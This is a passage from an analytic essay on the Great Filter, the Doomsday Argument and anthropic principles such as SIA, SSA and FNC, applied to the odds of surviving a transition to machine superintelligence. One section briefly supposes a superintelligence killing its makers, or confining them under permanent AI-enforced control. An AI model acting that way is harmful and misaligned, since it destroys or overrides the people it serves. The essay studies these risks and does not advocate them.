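The table applies this to three invented theories about the transition, assuming that three other civilisations have been through it. The last three columns give the probability of silence.

| Theory | Survivors expand | Machines replace them and expand | Nothing expands | We notice every expansion | We miss half of the survivors' expansions | We miss half of the machines' expansions |
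|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe machines | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.0125% | 12.5% | 0.04% |
| Hostile machines that spread | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.0125% | 0.04% | 12.5% |
| Transitions that end in silence | 5% | 5% | 90% | 72.9% | 79.1% | 79.1% |

If we would notice every expansion, the empty sky favours the theory that transitions end in silence over the theory that machines are safe, and over the theory that they are hostile, by more than 5,800 to 1 in each case. It is no evidence about whether machines are safe or hostile. The ratio also depends on other civilisations having reached the transition. If none has, an empty sky is certain under all three theories and is no evidence about what the transition is like.

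In the running example, replacement has a probability of 5 per cent and human-led expansion 90 per cent. Suppose someone concludes from the silence that the chance of any visible expansion from Earth is only 1 per cent. Replacement then falls to about 0.05 per cent and human-led expansion to about 0.95 per cent, but the odds between them are still 1 to 18. The person should worry less about machines filling the galaxy, but only because they now expect that almost nothing will. The other 99 per cent includes futures in which a machine kills everyone but never expands visibly from Earth.

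This calculation also assumes that the person's views on how easily civilisations expand and on who would be in charge are independent. If someone instead thinks that the machines best able to cross space are also the hardest to control, evidence against expansion would lower their probability of replacement more than their probability of human-led expansion.

The last two columns of the table show how much unequal visibility could matter. If we would miss half of the survivors' expansions but none of the machines', silence favours safe machines over hostile ones by about 300 to 1. If we would miss half of the machines' expansions instead, the odds are reversed.

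It isn't obvious whether expansion by hostile machines would be easier to see than expansion by survivors. A machine with a single goal might use every star it could reach, while survivors might leave most of the galaxy wild. But a single machine could also stay at home, and a civilisation with many independent groups would expand if only one of them chose to. Survivors would probably send out machines too. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that both kinds of expansion would be equally visible. Anyone reassured by the fact that we see no expansion needs an argument that hostile machines would be easier to see.

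### How a superintelligence could leave the sky empty

Grace's objection applies only to machines that expand visibly, and a superintelligence might not. It might depend on its makers for electricity, new chips and repairs, and kill them before it could manage without them. Garrett finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would have this weakness, and a machine that planned ahead would wait until it was self-sufficient. A superintelligence would therefore fail this way only through a mistake, or if it were clever enough to destroy a civilisation but not to maintain itself. It is hard to see why almost every civilisation would build such a machine.

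A superintelligence might also have a goal that it could achieve at home and then shut down. Or it might keep its makers alive and prevent them from leaving. This second possibility is one of the more plausible, because a machine that could watch everyone might enforce the ban permanently. Hanson's *Beware future filters* lists a dictatorship that stops growth as a possible late filter. Such a dictatorship, with AI as its means of control, would be a form of confined survival.

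Suppose, for illustration, that each transition has a 27 per cent chance of ending in silence, whether by one of these routes or for some other reason. An empty sky requires every civilisation to have stayed silent, so its probability is 0.27 raised to the power of the number of civilisations. That is about 7 per cent for two civilisations and about 2 in a million for ten.

Listing things that might go wrong is therefore not enough to explain the silence. However, multiplying the probabilities assumes that each civilisation's outcome is independent of the others. Suppose that 5 of the 27 percentage points come from a physical barrier that would stop every machine in the universe, and the other 22 come from accidents that vary between civilisations. Silence from ten civilisations then has a probability of about 5 per cent, almost all from the barrier. Anyone sure that ten civilisations had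 reached the transition should become almost certain that the barrier exists.

Such a barrier would also be a problem for *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, a forum post which argues that AI could easily colonise the universe once built, so the filter must come earlier. One commenter replies that the argument has some force but its conclusion is too strong. If there is a Great Filter, something surprising must be true, so we should take even unlikely possibilities seriously, including that we misunderstand astrophysics. This is correct, and it means that seeing no sign of alien civilisations should make us less confident that machines can spread easily.

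Discovering a universal barrier to travel would still not change the odds that civilizations survive superintelligence, because the barrier would confine survivors and hostile machines equally. Silence is evidence that AI kills its makers only if there is some reason why AI would kill almost all of them and then remain invisible. None of the routes above provides a convincing reason for both.

### Ivliev's quiet expansion

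Machines might also expand without our noticing. In May 2026, Sergey Popov argued that civilisations would increasingly leave major decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see little point in expanding through the galaxy for prestige or romance. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev accepts that AI might reject an interstellar empire, but he thinks it would still want backups in case of a disaster at home.

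He bases his argument on a threshold he calls "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry". A civilisation reaches it when its machines can mine, manufacture, repair themselves and launch interstellar probes with little help from living beings. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from it. Beyond that point, launching probes would take few resources. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre near the Earth's orbit in nine hours. At one launch a year, a civilisation would need about 10,000 years to send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

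Ivliev says that backups are rational if

p × V > c

where p is the chance of a catastrophe at home in a billion years, V is the value of surviving it, and c is the cost of the backups as a share of the civilisation's energy. This is too simple. It compares a value with a share of energy, and it counts the whole loss as a benefit even if a backup would prevent only part of it. A machine that cared only about finishing a task at home would also have no reason to send one. But Ivliev needs only some civilisations to want backups, and he is right that the cost would be very small.

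He expects these probes to be small, to use little power and to avoid living planets, so astronomers looking for enclosed stars could easily miss them. But he would expect to find probes or traces of mining in the Solar System if an old civilisation had passed the threshold near enough to reach us. He thinks the simplest explanation for their absence is that no such civilisation arose, which puts the filter before the threshold. The difficulty of controlling AI could be part of that filter.

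The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence against large engineering projects. Ivliev admits that searches for artefacts are underdeveloped, and an inactive 10-kilogram probe on an asteroid would be very hard to find. It is also unclear whether every expansion would be quiet. Ivliev rejects Popov's view partly because civilisations have different values and only a few would need to send probes. By the same reasoning, if even one civilisation started dismantling planets, we would have a chance of seeing it.

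If expansion is usually quiet, some of what looks like a late filter could be successful expansion that we cannot see, whether the machines serve their makers or have replaced them. But several of Ivliev's reasons for restraint, such as protecting living worlds and preserving genomes, depend on caring about life. A hostile machine might not care about life and might be more conspicuous. Silence would then be some evidence against hostile machines that spread, but how strong it is would depend on guesses about what hostile machines and those that care about life would want.

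### Miller's argument that two risks can be better than one

Grace's objection implies that a late filter and a hostile AI that expands are largely alternatives. If almost every civilisation ends without expanding, we will probably not survive to build a machine that spreads through the galaxy. If civilisations at our stage often build such machines, few can have reached our stage, and most of the filter must be behind us. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, builds Bayesian models in which people receive evidence for both dangers but know that at most one threatens them. He concludes that convincing evidence for both dangers should possibly make humanity more optimistic than convincing evidence for only one.

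This is not true of all evidence. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent probability to a late filter, 10 per cent to a hostile AI that expands, and 80 per cent to neither. They then find evidence that is 20 times as probable if there is a late filter as otherwise. Their probability of facing either danger rises from 20 to 72 per cent. If they also find equally strong, independent evidence for hostile AI, that probability rises further, to 83 per cent.

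A second warning can make someone more optimistic if it casts doubt on the first. Suppose the same person has two alarms, one for each danger, and faces at most one of the dangers. There is an 80 per cent chance that both alarms are perfectly reliable, and a 20 per cent chance that both are useless and each sounds half the time whether or not its danger is real. If only the alarm for the late filter sounds, the probability that the person faces one of the dangers is about 69 per cent. If both sound, the alarms must be useless, because two reliable alarms could never sound together. The probability of danger is then 20 per cent, as it was before either alarm sounded.

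Miller's conclusion is therefore possible, but it requires the evidence for hostile AI and the evidence for a late filter to be unreliable for related reasons. For example, people who worry about both dangers might be too ready to believe in catastrophes generally. The conclusion also requires that the two dangers exclude each other. They would not exclude each other if superintelligence killed its makers and then left no trace, because the hostile AI would be the late filter, and evidence for one would be evidence for the other.

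## Adding anthropic assumptions to the Great Filter

An empty sky is about equally likely whether life rarely reaches our stage or often reaches it and then almost always fails. More civilisations reach our stage in the second, bleaker case, and anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA) has to count that as evidence for it. Katja Grace made this argument in 2010 and called it SIA doomsday.

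### Three worlds with three planets each

Grace explained the argument with a diagram, which Hanson reproduced in his blog post *Very Bad News*. The diagram shows three possible worlds with three planets each, and in each world a filter stops two of the planets. The filter acts before life begins in the first world, before intelligence evolves in the second, and before anyone colonises space in the third. The first two worlds therefore have one planet each with intelligent life, while the third has three. Someone who knows only that intelligence recently appeared on their planet could be on any of these five. If the three worlds start out equally likely, SIA raises the probability of the third from 1/3 to 3/5, and most civilisations in that world are about to fail.

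The shift is much larger with realistic numbers. Mark Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* quotes an example from Grace, in which someone thinks there is a one in a billion chance that half the filter is still ahead, and is otherwise sure that at most one order of magnitude of it remains. Grace says that SIA should make this person fairly confident that half the filter is ahead. We can check this using Hanson's total of 22 orders of magnitude. If 11 are ahead, about 100 billion civilisations have reached our stage among 10²² stars. If only one is ahead, about ten civilisations have. SIA therefore multiplies the odds by 10 billion, which turns odds of one to a billion into ten to one.

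This is awkward for people who adopted SIA to escape the Doomsday Argument. SIA cancels the doomsday shift because a long human history and a short one each contain one person with our birth rank. But theories about the filter differ in how many people are in our position. If three civilisations reach our stage instead of one, three people have a birth rank of 117 billion, so knowing our rank does not cancel the extra weight SIA gives to theories in which more civilisations get this far.

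Hanson was in this awkward position. In 1998 he had rejected the Doomsday Argument, arguing that merely existing is informative, and he later used SIA to help explain why time seems to run in one direction. After seeing Grace's diagram, he wrote in *Very Bad News* that he would "drastically increase" his estimate of existential risk. He also became much keener on refuges where some people might survive a disaster.

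### How far the filter moves

Xu, who based his post on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, gives an example we can calculate exactly. Let p be the chance that a star produces a civilisation at our stage, and e the chance that such a civilisation goes on to expand between galaxies. Suppose we infer from the empty sky that p × e is about 10⁻¹⁰, and that p lies between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1, with equal probability for each tenfold range. Under SIA, we then multiply the probability of each value by p, because the number of civilisations like ours is proportional to p.

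| Chance that a star produces a civilisation like ours | Chance that such a civilisation expands | Before SIA | After SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a billion | 10% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 10% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 10% | 0.9% |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | Better than 1 in 10 million | 70% | 0.1% |

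Before SIA, this person's average estimate of our chance of expanding is about 4 per cent. Afterwards it is about 2 in a billion.

The result depends heavily on the lowest value of e the person allowed. If they had been certain from the start that at least one civilisation in 1,000 expands, p could not exceed 10⁻⁷. SIA would then put 90 per cent of the probability on a chance of expansion between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. That is still a bad outlook, but the lower end of the range is ten million times higher than before. SIA shifts each person's beliefs towards the most severe late filter they had not already ruled out, and very few people have thought carefully about which late filters to rule out.

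The effect of SIA also depends on what someone means by a 10 per cent chance of failing the transition. If they are sure that one civilisation in ten fails and the other nine expand, SIA changes nothing, because they give no probability to any other theory. But they may mean that they don't know what usually happens, and give 10 per cent to the theory that nearly all civilisations fail. The next table uses this second meaning and splits the 10 per cent as before between extinction without successors and replacement. It assumes that one civilisation in 1,000 still expands if extinction is the usual result, and that practically all expand on the other two theories.

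| What usually happens at the transition | Before SIA | After SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction without successors | 5% | 98.1% |
| Replacement | 5% | 0.1% |
| Human-led expansion | 90% | 1.8% |

These are the same percentages that the Doomsday Argument gave when AI minds counted as observers. The match is exact because both calculations use a factor of 1,000, but the similarity doesn't depend only on that choice. Machines that replace their makers and spread fail as a late filter just as survivors who spread do, so the odds between these two outcomes stay at 1 to 18. SIA doomsday is a reason to fear transitions that leave nothing expanding. If confined survival had been given half of the 5 per cent in the first row, it would have ended up with half of the 98.1 per cent.

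### Grace's comparison of three principles

Grace (2010) developed the argument in her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, which also covers the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and full non-indexical conditioning (FNC). She finds that SIA and FNC reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, while SSA gives different results with some parameters. She concludes that if we are confident that one of the three principles is correct, we must consider extinction more likely than we did before.

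FNC agrees with SIA because Alice's exact memories are more likely to occur somewhere if more civilisations reach her stage. SSA favours worlds where a larger share of the reference class is in our position, so its answer depends on who else is in the class. The table below shows this for the three worlds in Grace's diagram. In the second row, each planet with life contributes as many simple organisms to the class as a civilisation contributes people. In the third, the one civilisation in each world that gets through eventually has 1,000 times as many members as a civilisation at our stage.

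| Reference class under SSA | Filter before life | Filter before intelligence | Filter before colonisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations at our stage only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Those civilisations and simple life | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Those civilisations and later colonists | 20% | 20% | 60% |

If the reference class includes simple organisms, SSA counts against a filter between them and us, since such a filter would make us a small minority of the class. If it includes colonists, SSA favours a filter between us and them, which is the Doomsday Argument. If it includes only people at our stage, SSA has no effect. Grace's conclusion is therefore too strong for anyone who accepts SSA and chooses this narrow class, as Bostrom's preferred version of SSA permits.

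Neal had calculated the effect of silence under FNC four years earlier, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, and got a much milder result. In his model, p is the chance that someone with your memories arises if no other species interferes. Other species arise at a rate proportional to p, and f measures how likely each one is to colonise the Earth or make itself known. The probability that you exist and see no one is then

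P(someone like you exists) = p × e^(−fpV)

where V measures how much of the past universe could have affected us. For given f and V, this is highest when fpV is 1, so that we should expect about one other species to have interfered. Neal thinks the Fermi paradox is unsurprising on this view, because when the expected number is one, there is a good chance that the actual number is zero.

Neal then considers a single factor in f, which could be the chance that a technological civilisation avoids destroying itself. Its average starts at 11.1 per cent and falls to between 8.9 and 9.7 per cent, depending on V. He calls this disturbing but expects FNC to produce less extreme pessimism than the Doomsday Argument. The drop is small largely because his prior puts 95 per cent of the probability for this factor between about 4 and 25 per cent, so it gives almost no probability to the severe late filters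 that FNC would favour. With Xu's much wider prior, FNC would give results as pessimistic as SIA's.

### Slow ships and rare expansion

So far the number of civilisations has been limited only by how many expansions we could have overlooked. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, add the fact that an expanding civilisation takes up space in which others could have evolved. In their model, civilisations at our stage appear at random at a rate γ, a fraction q of them expand, and each expansion spreads in all directions at speed v. The number of civilisations that find themselves at our stage in an unoccupied region is proportional to

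γ × e^(−γ × q × v³ × s)

The exponential is the fraction of space still free today, and s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. If q or v is small, civilisations can be very common without filling space. Olson and Ord give γ equal probability in every tenfold range because its value is uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude. After integrating over γ, they find that SIA divides the prior probability of each value of q by q, and that of each value of v by v³.

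The effect on speed is dramatic. They imagine someone who attends two equally convincing lectures and comes out undecided between a maximum practical speed of 0.1 and 0.9 times the speed of light. SIA makes this person 99.9 per cent sure of the lower speed, because slow expansion leaves room for roughly 1,000 times as many civilisations like ours. (The exact ratio is 729.)

Astronomers could reverse this by searching for expanding civilisations and finding none. When expansion is slow, its light reaches us long before the colonists do, so a complete search should find something. If the search would have detected every expansion whose light has reached us, a null result makes the two speeds equally likely again. If it would have detected only a tenth of them, a null result lowers the 99.9 per cent to about 88 per cent.

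Finding no expanding civilisations in the sky does not change the estimate of q. When q is lower, SIA favours a higher rate of civilisations in exact proportion, so the expected number of visible expansions is the same for every q. Only the start of humanity's own expansion would restore the original estimate, and Olson and Ord point out that this reassurance would come too late to be useful.

They also deny that harmless causes alone explain the smaller q. If q is the product of several independent chances, such as surviving until starships are possible and then choosing to build them, SIA divides the prior probability of each possible value of a chance by that value. This is correct, but it can lower some chances far more than others. Suppose a person thinks the chance of survival lies somewhere between 50 and 100 per cent, with every value equally likely. SIA lowers their average from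 75 to about 72 per cent. If the same person thinks it equally likely that all survivors can expand or that only one in a million can, SIA makes them 99.9999 per cent sure of the second. Almost all of the fall in their estimate of q then comes from the lower chance of expansion.

Olson and Ord suggest a test using Breakthrough Starshot, a project that aimed to send tiny probes to a nearby star at a fifth of the speed of light. They say that if SIA is right, we should expect the project to meet frustrating difficulties, and that easy success at much higher speeds would discredit the predictions about both speed and survival. Engineers could check this prediction, which is a merit of the argument. But the test is only as strong as the shift towards low speeds, and astronomers' failure to see any expansions has already weakened that shift by an amount that Olson and Ord leave open.

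### Finnveden's estimate of our neighbours

Lukas Finnveden built a similar model with a more detailed history of planet formation. He multiplies the chances that an Earth-like planet produces life, that this life becomes intelligent, and that an intelligent species sends probes to other galaxies. To avoid assuming that life is common, he starts with a median of one origin of life per 10¹⁰⁰ planets, with an uncertainty of 50 orders of magnitude in either direction. He calculates that about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ planets could have produced a civilisation whose probes, travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light, would have reached our galaxy by now, but no probes have arrived.

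With SIA, Finnveden's median estimate is that one planet in about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ produces an intergalactic civilisation. The expected number of arrivals in our galaxy is then about 0.7, close to the value of one that Neal's formula favours. Finnveden's simulations imply that if Earth's descendants set out now, they would find about 95 per cent of the reachable universe already taken when they arrived. Other civilisations would eventually have settled about two-thirds of the remaining 5 per cent. These results change little when he varies the speed of travel or when planets form.

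This sounds more optimistic than Xu's example, but Finnveden excludes severe late filters from the start. He assumes that the share of civilisations at our stage that expand is between 1 in 10,000 and 100%, and he gives each tenfold range equal probability. He leaves out lower shares because if almost no civilisation can expand, nothing people do now will have much effect on the distant future.

Even within these limits, SIA gives a pessimistic result. Because we see no other civilisations, the product of the three chances must lie within a fairly narrow range, so a lower chance of expansion goes with more civilisations at our stage, which SIA favours. SIA lowers the average chance that a civilisation like ours expands from about 11 per cent to roughly 1 in 1,100, with about 90 per cent of the probability on chances below 1 in 1,000. Finnveden's 5 per cent of the universe is the share we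 could expect if we turned out to be one of the rare civilisations that expand.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* proposes another way that the universe could contain many civilisations without our seeing any. In its model, self-reproducing probes prevent new civilisations from arising, so observers can exist only in regions the probes have not reached. The paper argues that SIA tacitly supports this model. The support is weak, because a late filter also explains why we see no other civilisations, and it does so without removing any observers. If the probes had taken over 99.9 per cent of the universe, a universe with equally fertile planets and no probes would have 1,000 times as many civilisations like ours, and SIA would multiply its relative odds by that factor.

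### Objections about dates and priors

The forum post *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* objected that the number of other civilisations should not matter, because only one planet in the observable universe can contain our exact experiences, including our knowledge of Earth's continents and history. Its author later withdrew the objection. Suppose there are four planets, and that life arises on one of them if the filter is early and on all four if it is late. The chance that anyone lives on Earth is 25% with an early filter and 100% with a late one, which favours the late filter by four to one. Comparing only theories on which we already exist leaves out this difference in probability.

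Another post, *SIA won't doom you*, raises two problems, the first about timing. A civilisation that arose 2,000 years after its galaxy formed would have no reason to suspect a filter, since no others would have had time to appear. SIA therefore applies only to civilisations that reach our stage at about the same date as us, and does not by itself imply that earlier ones existed. Grace replied in the comments that this makes no difference if the proportions are the same at other dates.

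The post's author answered by describing a possible universe in which life gets going slowly everywhere and the galaxy is only now filling with civilisations at our level. These civilisations need not have a filter ahead of them, and SIA favours such a universe too. This exception is valid, but it requires remarkable timing. Settling the galaxy takes at most about 100 million years, or 1 per cent of the age of its disc, so nearly every civilisation would have to arise within the last 100 million years, on planets whose ages differ by billions of years. SIA can make up for a very small prior, so a defender of SIA doomsday should still include this case in the calculation.

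The other problem is the choice of prior. *SIA won't doom you* describes four equally likely worlds, two with an early filter and two with a late one. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilisations as the other. SIA doubles the weight of the world with more civilisations in both pairs, so the probability of a late filter stays at a half. Grace replied that the example works only because its early-filter worlds have more planets. If we compare worlds with the same number of planets, SIA favours the late filter.

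Grace is right about this, since the number of planets has no obvious connection with where the filter is. The post concedes that SIA probably increases the chance of doom slightly, but there is no good reason to expect the increase to be slight. The examples from Xu and Neal show that the increase can be tiny or enormous, depending on how severe a late filter the prior allows.

### Counting simulated people

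Xu and Shulman accept that SIA favours a late filter if the only people in our position are those on ordinary planets. But an advanced civilisation might run computer simulations of people who seem to live at our stage. In his simulation argument, Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours very probably die out before they can run such simulations, those that can run them almost never do, or we are almost certainly in one. SIA strongly favours the third, because the simulations would add enormous numbers of people with experiences like ours.

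Xu supposes that an intergalactic civilisation would create a trillion times as many such people per galaxy as would live there if civilisations were common but never expanded. If the two theories were otherwise equally likely, SIA would favour the theory with expansion and simulations by a trillion to one. Under this assumption, a late filter reduces the number of observers, because it stops civilisations before they can run the simulations.

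The best case for SIA is therefore one in which expanding civilisations use nearly all the available matter. Colonists travel quickly compared with the time civilisations take to evolve, so about one expanding civilisation per reachable region is enough. It makes almost no difference whether that civilisation is the only one that evolved there or the only one in a billion that got through a late filter, so the push in Xu's earlier table disappears.

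Doubts about simulations are not enough to restore the SIA doomsday argument. Even if the chance that simulated people are possible, conscious and made in these numbers is only one in a million, multiplying it by a trillion still leaves odds of a million to one in favour of the expanding civilisations. A late filter would remain more likely only if the odds against the simulations were worse than a trillion to one, and it is hard to see how anyone could be so sure about what distant civilisations do with their computers.

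The reply works against people who accept SIA, but it commits them to believing that they are almost certainly simulated. Xu and Shulman do not endorse SIA. They argue that anyone who has already put it ahead of ordinary evidence about the filter cannot consistently reject what it implies about simulations. Many people will see this implication as a further reason to reject SIA. FNC has a related difficulty, which Xu mentions in a note. The method is meant for universes where nobody else has your exact memories, yet it strongly favours universes full of people who do.

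Rejecting SIA may not be enough to avoid the conclusion that we are simulated. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) considers civilisations that lie dormant until the universe is colder and computation takes less energy. Most observers would then live in the far future, and according to the paper, both SIA and SSA may favour the view that we are in a simulation run in that era. Under SSA, this conclusion requires a reference class that includes simulated people, so someone who favours a narrower class could reject it.

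The reply is also less reassuring than it seems. If we are not simulated, the simulated people are irrelevant to the calculation, and SIA again makes a late filter more likely. If we are simulated, simulating a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy would take far more computing power than simulating one confined to a planet, so whoever runs the simulation may well switch it off before we get that far. Someone who accepts SIA can therefore be optimistic about civilisations in general and still expect ours never to expand.

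On this view, somebody must have expanded to build the computers that run the simulations, which is evidence that expansion can follow a transition to machine superintelligence. This doesn't indicate that the transition went well for the people who lived through it, since machines that had replaced their makers could run the simulations just as easily.

### Counting in an infinite universe

A commenter on *SIA won't doom you* avoids the late-filter conclusion differently. SIA favours an infinite universe over any finite one, but an infinite universe contains infinitely many civilisations like ours whether they arise around every star or around one star in 10³⁰. Once we are sure the universe is infinite, SIA gives us no further reason to favour the higher density, so it no longer supports a late filter.

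The commenter acknowledges that this has a drawback, because if SIA no longer distinguishes between large infinite populations, it cannot cancel the doomsday shift either. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin work out what follows under SSA in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*. According to the theory of inflation, they say, our universe is infinite and contains infinitely many civilisations. Unless long-lived civilisations are a tiny fraction of these, nearly all individuals live late in the history of a long-lived civilisation. We live early, so long-lived civilisations are probably extremely rare. This conclusion is about civilisations in general and applies to ours only as one of them.

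*Universal Doomsday* (2013) finds that this version is only mildly pessimistic for many reasonable priors. Suppose that long-lived civilisations have 1,000 times as many members as short-lived ones, and that someone initially considers every fraction of long-lived civilisations equally likely. The argument reduces their estimated chance of being in a long-lived civilisation from 50 per cent to about 14 per cent. The ordinary Doomsday Argument, which considers a single civilisation, would reduce it to 0.1 per cent. The reduction is smaller in this version because a universe where a few per cent of civilisations last still contains many people in our position.

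Supporters of SIA can reject the infinite-universe reply by counting observers per unit of volume instead of in total, as Olson and Ord do. A universe with a civilisation around every tenth star then gets more weight than one where civilisations are a trillion times rarer, even if both are infinite, which fully restores the argument for a late filter. This is probably the natural way to extend SIA, because otherwise SIA would stop having any effect as soon as astronomers became convinced that space is infinite. But someone who finds SIA doomsday unbelievable can reject this extension.

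FNC offers no such choice, because it breaks down once every theory guarantees that somebody has your exact memories. It then favours neither an early filter nor a late one, but for the same reason, your memory of an experiment is not evidence for any theory about its result. Neal advises ignoring the infinity for now. SIA doomsday and FNC then agree about the finite region we can study.

A person who wants to avoid both forms of pessimism can use SSA with a reference class of people who live before the transition. This choice removes the doomsday shift, as before, and in an infinite universe it does not raise the probability of a late filter. However, it requires giving up SIA and relying on a class boundary that still has no independent justification.

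## Combining the results with other evidence and acting on them

### A starting probability

So far the 10 per cent chance of failing the transition has been an assumption, but it is close to AI researchers' own estimates. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some respondents estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 10 per cent.

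That figure is rough. Other respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome from future AI advances of any kind, and their median was only 5 per cent. It should have been at least as high as the first figure, because loss of control is just one way AI advances could lead to that outcome. The survey is also three years old, and AI has changed a great deal in that time. But its question does cover the right outcomes, since "disempowerment" includes replacement and the worst kinds of confined survival as well as extinction.

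Neither the Doomsday Argument nor the Great Filter could have supplied this number. The Carter–Leslie calculation and the empty sky can only adjust an existing estimate, and Gott's rule takes no account of any particular danger. The starting estimate also shouldn't already reflect either argument. Anyone whose 10 per cent includes a worry about the empty sky will count the same evidence twice if they adjust for it again.

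### Turchin's allowance for doubt

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with all humans in the reference class, the running example turns 10 per cent into 99.1. Few people are sure enough of SSA to accept that, and few are sure enough that it is wrong to ignore it. Turchin, in *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, treats this as logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, like a mathematician's doubt about an unproved theorem. He proposes to give the Doomsday Argument itself a probability. If that probability is w, a natural way to use it is

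P(failure) = w × P(failure with the shift) + (1 − w) × P(failure without it)

Someone who is 20 per cent confident in the argument then gets 0.2 × 99.1% + 0.8 × 10%, or about 28 per cent.

Turchin estimates w by counting researchers. He lists eight supporters and eleven opponents, which gives 8/19, or 0.42. He then weights each side by its average h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's papers, and gets 0.74. However, he divides the opponents' total score of 158 by 20 instead of 11. Correcting this raises their average from 7.9 to 14.4 and lowers the result to 0.62. The list is also debatable, because the supporters include Bostrom, who considers the argument inconclusive, and Grace, whose argument is about the Great Filter. Without those two, the head count gives 0.35. Turchin settles on roughly even odds for practical purposes, but publications are a poor guide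 here, because people write papers against arguments that annoy them and may not bother to write about arguments they think are obviously wrong.

The next table shows how the average depends on w and on the starting chance of failure, with the same two totals as in the running example.

| Confidence in the Doomsday Argument | Starting chance of 1% | Starting chance of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 10.9% |
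| 5% | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 19.0% | 27.8% |
| 42% | 38.8% | 47.4% |

At 20 per cent confidence, somebody who thinks the machines are ten times as dangerous as another person does ends up with an estimate less than one and a half times as high, because most of each estimate is w, the 20 per cent itself. The same happens whenever one of the methods in an average gives a probability near 100 per cent, whether the argument for it is good or bad. The 99.1 per cent also comes from the most extreme version of the shift. With the spread of smaller successful futures used earlier, the shift raised 10 per cent only to 42, which makes the average about 16 per cent instead of 28.

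Part of the other 80 per cent also belongs to views that would change the estimate. If someone gives 10 of those 80 percentage points to SIA doomsday, which on the earlier assumptions made a failed transition about 98 per cent likely, the average rises to about 37 per cent. Giving points to the view that we are probably simulated would lower it.

A more basic difficulty is deciding when to take the average. The 28 per cent comes from applying each method separately and then averaging the results. But suppose a person who does not yet know their birth rank gives 20 per cent to SSA and 80 per cent to the self-indication assumption (SIA), and treats these as rival theories that predict what the rank will be. Under SIA, they would expect a huge history and therefore a very high rank. Learning that the rank is only 117 billion counts heavily against SIA and leaves them about 95 per cent confident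 of failure. A supporter of SIA will answer that a rule for reasoning is not a prediction and that no birth rank could refute it. That seems right, but it also makes it unclear what the 20 per cent was a probability of. Averaging is a reasonable way to avoid ignoring an argument one can't refute, but the resulting 28 per cent isn't a measurement and should carry much less weight than a figure from studying the machines.

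### Whether survival so far shows that we are safe

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, warn against lowering the starting figure because humanity has survived every danger so far. Nobody can find in their own planet's past a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing, so part of the range of possible histories is hidden from every observer. The paper calls this hidden part the anthropic shadow.

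Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption. It happens with probability P, and humans survive it with probability Q. Given that we exist, the chance that it happened is

P(it happened | we exist) = P × Q / (1 − P + P × Q)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 1 in 11. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times what survivors would guess from their own past, and the factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history cannot justify any confidence about how likely events are if they would certainly have killed everyone. They mainly have in mind natural hazards such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars.

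Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but denies that survivors will underestimate the danger. The formula predicts what survivors will find given P, but survivors need to infer P from what they have found. Suppose people have lived through eleven periods with one eruption, and each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of ending all life. They are comparing a theory that puts the chance of an eruption at 1 in 11 per period with one that puts it at 1 in 2.

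| Evidence | Odds of the safer theory against the more dangerous one |
|---|---|
| Life has survived eleven periods | 281 to 1 in favour |
| Given that it survived, there was one eruption | 3.9 to 1 against |
| Both together | 72 to 1 in favour |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Survivors on a dangerous planet will usually find few eruptions in their past, so finding few is weak evidence of safety and can even be evidence of danger. But surviving at all is strong evidence of safety, and it easily outweighs the shadow. A quicker calculation gives the same answer. Once the survivors know that there was exactly one eruption, their chance of surviving it was 1 in 10 on either theory, so this factor cancels. They can then estimate the risk from the eleven trials as they would from eleven coin tosses.

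The usual case for an anthropic shadow compares us to someone fishing with a net whose holes are six inches wide. She catches only large fish, so she learns nothing about small ones. Thomas points out that this comparison assumes that the size of the holes is unrelated to the fish in the pond. If an expert had made the net to catch everything in that pond, its wide holes would be good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Our survival is likewise evidence that catastrophes are rare, because we were much more likely to survive if they are. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, makes a similar point about a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. People there who already know their history learn nothing more about the risk from the sky's colour.

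Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives safely on Mars and studies the Earth's record. Unlike Jack, who lives on Earth, she could have discovered that life there had ended. But they both have the same facts, and the only thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack. It is hard to see why that should change how dangerous he thinks volcanoes are.

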